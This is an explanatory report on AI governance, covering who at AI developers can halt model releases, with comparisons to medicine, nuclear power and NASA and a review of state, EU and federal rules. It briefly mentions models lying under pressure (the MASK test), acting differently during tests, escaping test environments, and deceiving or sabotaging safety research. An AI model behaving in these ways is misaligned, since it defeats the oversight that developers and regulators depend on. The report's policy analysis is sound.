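Microsoft's framework includes one of the firmer promises to stop. If the company finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can. The framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, although directors do not have to approve individual models. Microsoft reportedly began testing GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the joint safety board's approval, which is a reason to ask how such promises work in practice. Microsoft made this promise after that test, and no public case has yet shown whether the company would keep it.

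Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, is more precise about who is involved. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the evaluation team reports this to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before deployment. Amazon promised not to deploy a model above a threshold without appropriate safeguards, but this promise does not cover training.

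One of those three recipients runs the team that built the model. That executive knows the model best and probably has the most to lose from a delay, which is a good reason to send the report to the other two as well. The framework gives outside directors no role in the decision.

Both procedures also depend on test results. Amazon evaluated its Nova Premier model under the framework in 2025 and found it below the critical thresholds, so the senior leaders had no dangerous capability to consider. There is no publicly known case from 2025 or 2026 of executives at either company refusing a release on safety grounds.

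### Meta and xAI

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework gave an unnamed "leadership team" the right to approve releases. After reviewing a model's remaining risk, the team could approve it, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. Meta would not release a model rated high risk, and it would stop developing one rated critical until it could reduce the danger.

The date of approval mattered more at Meta than at most developers because it used to publish the weights of its leading models and could not recall them afterward. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

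Meta has since issued an Advanced AI Scaling Framework and a safety report for its Muse Spark model, so the 2025 rules may no longer describe its process. Zuckerberg's position is less likely to have changed. He controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and could replace directors who opposed him, so the board is a weaker check than its formal powers suggest.

In January 2026, Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, while it prepared a new version with parental controls. The decision followed months of public criticism. Like Google's removal of Gemma, it restricted a product already in use. The underlying models remained available.

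xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, relies more on numbers than on people. For example, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when under pressure. A fixed limit has the advantage that nobody can talk a nervous reviewer out of it. But a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass, and the framework did not give a named person or committee the job of deciding whether that was acceptable.

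xAI planned to make individual employees responsible for particular risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its framework did not give them the power to stop a launch. xAI also wrote that it "may" shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely. This wording allows a shutdown without requiring one, so it is weaker than Microsoft's promise to stop.

xAI has twice restricted Grok after public scandals. In July 2025 it briefly stopped the chatbot from posting text replies on the social network X, after Grok had praised Hitler. In January 2026 it limited image generation to paying users, and then blocked edits that undressed real people, after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access and other governments had opened investigations. Musk could presumably have ordered or prevented either restriction. In both cases Grok was already doing the harm in public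 when the company acted.

### What outside ratings can measure

Two groups grade AI developers partly on who has authority over risk. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' risk management in four areas. For governance, it looks for a named owner of each risk, a clear procedure for go or no-go decisions, a senior risk officer, internal audit, and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In grading governance, the panel considers how a company's structure supports safety and whether employees can report problems.

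| Developer | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| xAI | 18% | D |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Not in this round | Not graded |

These overall scores cover much besides the power to stop a release. A company could have an excellent procedure for deciding whether to release a model and still score poorly because its tests were weak. The scores also predate some large changes, including Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to stop unilaterally if it lacked the required safeguards.

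SaferAI and the institute both rate Anthropic and OpenAI highest and consider the other companies weak. They disagree about Meta, which SaferAI put slightly ahead of Google DeepMind and the institute put well behind. This may be partly because SaferAI's score depends heavily on a company's written framework, and Meta's 2025 framework had unusually clear rules for when to stop. The institute's panel also considered how companies tested their models and how much harm their products did.

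SaferAI later scored twelve frameworks at between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practice from each would have scored only 52 percent. One of the most common omissions was a capability threshold at which the company would pause development, so an officer or committee with the power to stop training often has no agreed point at which to use it.

Grades based on published documents can be too low or too high. Google's Launch Review forum appears in its progress report but not in its safety framework, so a grader who read only the framework would give no credit for it. In 2022, a grader could have given full marks to the joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft while Microsoft was bypassing it in India. The Future of Life Institute tries to address this by sending the companies a questionnaire, but their answers are still self-reported.

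A high governance score is therefore best read as evidence that a company has made promises someone could check. A company with a low score may have given nobody the authority to stop a release, or it may only be keeping the arrangement private.

### The five companies compared

The entries for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI follow their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Who decides | What the decision covers | If the holder says nothing | Who could overrule | Known use in 2025 and 2026 |
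|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Launch Review forum; members not named | Model releases, and some high-risk internal use under the framework | No release | Probably Kavukcuoglu or Pichai | Argon went to vetted defenders first; Gemma left AI Studio; decision-makers unnamed |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Deployment of high-risk models; the promise to pause also covers development | No deployment | Presumably the chief executive or the board | None known |
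| Amazon | Senior leadership | Safeguards for models above a critical threshold, before deployment | No deployment above the threshold | Presumably the chief executive or the board | None known |
| Meta | An unnamed leadership team | Release; the promise to stop also covers development of critical-risk models | No release | Zuckerberg | Teenagers lost access to AI characters; decision-maker unnamed |
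| xAI | No named approver | Numerical limits for deployment; a possible emergency shutdown | No rule | Presumably Musk | Grok's text replies and image tools restricted after scandals; decision-maker unnamed |

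## Powers to stop in medicine, nuclear power and spaceflight

There is no publicly documented case of a safety officer or committee at an AI company blocking a launch that the chief executive wanted. Medicine, nuclear power and spaceflight have given people similar powers for decades, and they provide more evidence of when such powers work.

### The Qualified Person in a drug factory

A company that makes medicines in the European Union must employ or retain a Qualified Person (QP), who certifies every batch before it goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) makes this a condition of the manufacturing license. The company must have a QP available "permanently and continuously", so it can't ship products while the post is empty. A QP normally needs a four-year university course in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and two years of practical experience.

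The QP has an approval right. The company may not sell a batch until the QP has entered it in a register, which inspectors can read for at least five years. If the QP is ill and has no deputy, the company must wait to sell the batch.

The QP certifies only that the factory made and checked the batch according to the law and the drug's marketing authorization. A regulator already accepted the drug itself when it granted that authorization. If the authorization allows a tablet to contain 95 to 105 milligrams of the active substance and a batch averages 91, the batch fails, and the sales department has little basis for objecting.

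The duty is also personal. National authorities can discipline a QP who neglects it and can suspend them as soon as proceedings begin. The directive also lets national law add other penalties. A QP who gives an employer the quick signature it wants therefore risks their own career. A reviewer at an AI company usually takes a greater personal risk by refusing a release, which may annoy the chief executive, than by approving too much, since no outside body can suspend them for that.

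The directive doesn't forbid a company to dismiss its QP, but the company must inform the regulator immediately if it replaces one unexpectedly, and the regulator will presumably want to know why. Anthropic's policy contains no such rule for its Responsible Scaling Officer. However, the European directive also lets a manufacturer with the right qualifications act as their own QP, which removes any independence.

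Evidence that QPs use this power is harder to find, because the register lists the batches that passed and the directive's rules on manufacturing don't require anyone to publish how many a QP refused.

The EU is replacing the directive with new medicines legislation that enters into force on December 23, 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). In *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, the European Medicines Agency expects the transition period to last until 2028.

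### The operator at a reactor's controls

In the United States, nuclear reactor operators hold individual licenses from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An industry standard that the commission endorsed in the 1970s gives the operator at the controls the authority and responsibility to shut the reactor down if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy, and they don't have to call the plant manager first.

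Deciding to stop a nuclear reactor often takes little judgment, because the operator can usually cite a numerical limit. Each plant has written limits on how much of its safety equipment must be working and how well. When the plant falls outside one of these limits, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the company to shut down or follow a remedy that the plant's technical rules already permit.

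However, the reactor keeps running if the operator does nothing, so the operator has only a power to object. To compensate, plants have automatic systems that shut the reactor down when measurements cross preset limits. The regulator can also order a shutdown, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also lets a plant depart from its license conditions in an emergency, if immediate action is needed to protect the public and no permitted step would be enough. At existing plants, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure.

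Federal law bars employers from punishing nuclear workers for raising safety concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires quality assurance staff to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. This requirement matters because a manager can sway a safety reviewer without threatening to fire them, just by reminding them of the deadline.

Operators regularly use their power to shut down a reactor. A plant must report an unplanned shutdown of a running reactor to the regulator within hours. The regulator publishes these reports, so outsiders can see when operators stopped a reactor by hand. The owner loses some electricity sales in an unplanned shutdown but doesn't treat it as a corporate crisis.

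When the government introduced licensing for reactor operators in 1955, its head of regulation, Harold Price, compared it to licensing pilots. The government would examine only competence and health, leaving management to decide who was "reliable and trustworthy", according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### How advice ended the torcetrapib trial

A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who review the results of a clinical trial while it is running. Its main job is to recommend that the sponsor, usually a drug company, continue, change or stop the trial (King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, 2024). US rules require such a committee only for certain emergency research (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). In most trials, then, the sponsor sets up the committee by choice and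 may legally ignore its advice.

Pfizer set up such a committee for its trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug that raised "good" cholesterol. Half the patients took torcetrapib with Lipitor, an established cholesterol drug, and half took Lipitor alone. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting torcetrapib. Pfizer (2006) said only the committee could see the safety results for each group. The committee reviewed deaths every month and a wider set of outcomes every quarter, according to DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006).

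In early November 2006 the committee told Pfizer that it saw no reason to stop the trial, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), but a month later it did see a reason. The group sizes below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010).

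| | Torcetrapib and Lipitor | Lipitor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,533 | 7,534 |
| Deaths when the committee advised stopping | 82 | 51 |
| Share of patients who had died | 1.09% | 0.68% |

That is 31 extra deaths, or about one for every 243 patients on torcetrapib. If the drug had made no difference, each of the 133 deaths would have been equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur a little under 1 percent of the time. A committee that checks every month gets many chances to see a fluke, so the evidence was somewhat weaker than this figure suggests. But heart failure and other problems were also more common with torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the final analysis, in which the risk of death was 58 percent higher with torcetrapib.

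*End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that the committee called on the evening of Friday, December 1. Pfizer's chief scientist heard at 7 the next morning, senior executives were on a conference call by 8, and less than three hours later they had decided to stop the trial. Pfizer says the news came on Saturday, not Friday. On either account, less than a day passed between the committee's advice and the halt.

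The committee's advice was binding in practice because ignoring it would have been so hard to defend. Pfizer had strong commercial reasons to hesitate, since its chief executive had praised the drug to investors on the Thursday and stopping meant writing off an investment of nearly $1 billion. But the committee knew something that nobody at Pfizer knew, and once it had advised stopping, executives could hardly ask thousands of patients to keep taking the pills. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, could also have ordered a halt.

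The trial was meant to follow patients for four and a half years on average, about three times as long as it did. If the extra deaths had continued at the same rate, there would have been about 93 instead of 31.

Advice doesn't always work this well. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* describes statistical stopping rules as guidelines for the committee rather than absolute rules, and committees often disagree about them. When the vote is split, a sponsor may consult a second group, according to *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*. A company that wanted to continue a trial could presumably find someone who agreed. Pfizer accepted the advice on torcetrapib at once, so that case doesn't show what happens when a company resists.

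The members' main protection is that they don't work for the sponsor and shouldn't own shares in it. Pfizer hired its committee and might have been able to replace it, but would have had to explain replacing it mid-trial to the doctors and the FDA.

### NASA's safety staff before and after Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited foam from coming loose, but it had done so on many earlier flights and NASA had kept flying.

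NASA's safety staff were supposed to provide checks and balances, but they depended on the shuttle program for much of their money and did not speak up. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB Report* concluded that their silence "undermined oversight" and that NASA had tolerated foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank "without sufficient engineering justification". The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the shuttle's budget and workforce had also shrunk by 40 percent in the 1990s.

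NASA had a threshold, but the people under pressure to launch could waive it. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The board recommended an independent technical authority and listed its minimum powers, which Spaceflight Now reproduced. Only this authority could grant waivers from technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The power to decide what counted as an anomaly would have stopped managers from treating foam strikes as routine maintenance. The joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft apparently had no power of this kind.

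The reform only partly succeeded. A task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of 15 recommendations before shuttles flew again in July 2005, according to BTW Media. Another large piece of foam came off on that flight, and NASA paused shuttle flights again.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next launch because of the remaining foam risk. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the danger was mainly to the shuttle because the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. The flight went well, but that doesn't prove he was right. Even after the reform, the two formal objections were only advisory. But everyone knew who had objected and who had decided, whereas none of OpenAI's announcements about its 2026 delays and releases made clear who had done either.

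### Do the comparisons carry over to AI?

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has argued in several papers that AI companies should borrow from older industries. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) adapts a model common in corporate risk management. In this model, managers who build a product are responsible for its risks, separate risk staff challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier examined whether an ethics board's decisions should be binding, among other questions.

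In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Schuett and Leonie Koessler reviewed methods from other safety-critical industries and concluded that these would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, but that skipping them would be a mistake.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued that nobody can properly assess the safety of a general-purpose model without first defining where and how people will use it. A reactor operator knows what the reactor is for, but people may use a chatbot to write a poem, get a diagnosis or break into a bank's network. Khlaaf doesn't reject the methods of older industries, but her argument means that a company can't show a model is safe simply by applying them.

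The difference in testing is probably the largest obstacle. Laboratories broadly agree on how to measure the contents of a tablet, but AI models sometimes behave differently during tests, and each company writes its own danger thresholds. The torcetrapib case looks closer to AI, because the committee had to judge an uncertain danger from incomplete evidence. But the committee could count deaths and compare them with deaths among 7,534 patients who weren't taking the drug. An AI developer worried about a catastrophe that has never happened has no deaths to count and no comparison group.

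Outside regulators matter almost as much. A drug company that sells uncertified batches can lose its license, and so can a utility that keeps a reactor running outside its limits. AI developers have some legal duties, but they don't need a license of this kind to operate. No outside agency licensed shuttle flights either, and of these four examples, only NASA's internal check failed disastrously. Four examples can't prove that having a regulator explains the difference, especially since drug and nuclear companies have had disasters too.

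People may also find it easier to use a power they use often. Refusing a batch or shutting down a reactor is an ordinary, if expensive, part of the job. At an AI company, a refusal could hold up the main product for weeks and might be the company's first. A reviewer who had already sent back several minor updates would probably find it easier to refuse a major model.

An AI company could adopt some of the older rules without an agreed test or a regulator. It could treat silence as refusal, pay its safety reviewers from a budget that the product teams don't control, and promise to announce promptly when it replaces the person who approves its models. It could also have outside evaluators send their results straight to the directors. Pfizer's committee likewise didn't have to wait for Pfizer to decide what it should see.

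## What laws and proposed laws require

No American law requires an AI developer to have someone who can stop a release, in the way that a European drug factory must have a Qualified Person. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a legislative proposal from December 2026, no US federal law requires a developer even to evaluate a model's risks before releasing it. California and New York require the largest developers to describe how they decide whether to release a model. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to hold a model back if its risks are unacceptable, but they choose who makes that judgment.

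### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* lists what the framework must cover, including "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The company must also explain how it weighs risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

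These clauses do not require a named person, an independent reviewer or a power to halt a release. A company could comply by writing that its chief executive reads the test results and decides. The California Legislature acknowledged this limit in *California SB 53* (2025), stating that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called the law "foundational but limited".

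A company can also change its framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, according to DLA Piper (2025). It could therefore loosen its rules and launch a model the next day, and the public might not see the new rules until four weeks later.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires the same kind of framework as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A much stricter version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California has no such ban, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill only on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law.

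New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might ask companies to identify who approves a release, although it is unclear whether it has the power to do so. Illinois has also enacted a law centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

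### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Developers can show that they are doing so by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the act still applies to it.

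Under the safety chapter, a company sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise it must add protections and reassess the model, and if necessary restrict it, withhold it or withdraw it from the market. The rule therefore covers three of the four things a company can stop, and arguably also the fourth, training, because training is part of development.

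The chapter also requires companies to divide responsibility for these risks, and suggests an arrangement that the EU will presume to be good enough. In that arrangement, a committee of the board or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the whole system works.

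This is the closest any of the three comes to requiring an independent safety officer. When Anthropic's chief science officer was also its Responsible Scaling Officer, he might not have qualified as the monitoring executive, because he was presumably also responsible for research. But the chapter doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto. The company must decide that the risk is acceptable, and its chief executive can make that decision.

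| | Named person | Independence | Power to halt | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No, only a published description | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | No, only a published description | Attorney general and the new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, as Hochul announced |
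| EU code and AI Act | Roles, but no names | For some roles, in the suggested arrangement | The company must not proceed if risk is unacceptable; no one person gets a veto | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $30 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $900 million in Europe, while California could seek $1 million for a single violation. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. It has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. California's attorney general can sue for a fine under SB 53, but the act doesn't let anyone order a model off the market.

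### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Under SB 53, companies can choose most of their own promises, but they can be penalized for breaking the ones they publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to get this rule enforced against OpenAI a few weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported the complaint on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

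OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards meant to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It judged that the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to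 measure autonomy.

The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the launch. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose and change its own plan, and only requires the company to follow the plan and be honest about it.

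The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It is unclear whether the office opened one.

OpenAI's reading of the framework may be right, but the company offered that reading in the same week that it needed it. Before SB 53, a dispute like this would have ended with each side posting its view online. Now a court could decide what the framework meant, and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning could become evidence, so staff who know this may take more care over close decisions.

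The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53. OpenAI later did the same with its Frontier Governance Framework, which omits some of OpenAI's older promises. Companies can legitimately keep a legal document separate from a more ambitious policy, but the attorney general's case is strongest when a company breaks the legal document. If that document doesn't mention an approval right, a chief executive who ignores whoever holds the right may be breaking only a voluntary policy.

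### Protection for people who report a breach

Suppose Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer refuses to approve Heron because of its hacking ability, and the chief executive dismisses the officer and launches the model the same day. Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly forbid the dismissal, but SB 53 might.

The act bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job, if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report, and reports to the attorney general and to a superior both count. A written warning to the chief executive could therefore protect the officer. If Anthropic then dismissed them, it would have to show that it would have done so without the warning.

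An engineer outside the safety teams might not qualify for protection under this part of SB 53, but could probably rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. That protection now extends to reports that a company broke its published framework, because SB 53 makes doing so illegal. The EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the act.

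These rules would have been useful during Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, which the public learned about 19 months later from someone who had left OpenAI. Today, an employee who knew of such a test could report it to the state if it broke a published framework.

But whistleblower protection covers the employee and doesn't stop the launch. Heron would stay on sale while lawyers argued about the dismissal. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. A complaint about the chief executive would therefore reach the board, but possibly not until its next regular meeting.

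### The three bills and Amodei's outline

As of early December 2026, three serious bills in Congress would give the federal government the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Some companies have given their own staff a similar right of approval. Independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

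Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill in July. It would have allowed the government to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The revised bill drops that provision, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

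The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

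Dario Amodei's November essay outlines legislation that is not yet a bill. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Unlike the other powers, the wait wouldn't depend on an official noticing a problem in time.

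| Proposal | Who could block a model | At what stage | If the government says nothing | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Deployment, and in the July version development | Presumably the model launches | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Before release | No launch | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Before release, with testing before internal use too | Unclear | Emergency orders almost immediately after enactment; most other powers after 18 months |
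| Amodei's outline | The government | Training, and use of a new model to build its successor | The wait still applies | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |

The FRONTIER Act seems to give the government the power to object, so an understaffed regulator would let models through. Under the MONITOR Act, an understaffed regulator would delay them, and companies would then press Congress for a deadline after which a model is treated as approved if the regulator hasn't responded.

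A separate bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power would help with a model already causing damage, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to check the model before release.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but the White House may not be receptive, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy.

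### Should the decision move outside the company?

The simplest argument for having someone outside the company decide whether to release a model is that companies have too much to gain from approving it. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). She pointed out that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

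An outside rule would also bind every American developer at once. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop unilaterally because careless competitors might carry on, and Transformer made a similar point about competition when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. A common rule largely removes that excuse, at least among companies subject to it. A chief executive also can't dismiss a federal official, but the president often can, so political pressure would replace commercial pressure on the decision.

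Speed is a serious objection to a federal gate on AI releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that such a gate could constrain releases only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep pace with every one. OpenAI's five release dates in the autumn of 2026 came about 19 days apart. If five developers kept up that pace for a year, the agency would face about 97 launches, or nearly two a week. It could skip minor releases, but someone would first have to determine which ones qualified.

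Legislation is even slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to act. The SAFE AI Act, for example, has an 18-month delay before most of it applies. At OpenAI's autumn pace, one company could release 29 models in that time.

The government also lacks people who can judge the evidence, and Paul Christiano's recusal from model evaluations makes the shortage worse. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would instead rely on private evaluators, but lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what the pitfalls are, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology thought that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

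David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised a different objection, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The charge is that a leading company wants rules that it can help write and afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Amodei had already acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that his company's support for regulation draws this accusation.

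Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's reporting on a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

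Officials would struggle to block Heron under that test because, before release, they might show that it was very good at hacking but could hardly show that a billion-dollar attack was imminent. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

Sacks's charge is weaker against the November outline. Blocking risky training and making developers wait before using a much stronger model would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its competitors, since it builds some of the strongest models. A leading company might still welcome rules that slow everyone down, because they would help it keep its lead. Congress could guard against that by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build.
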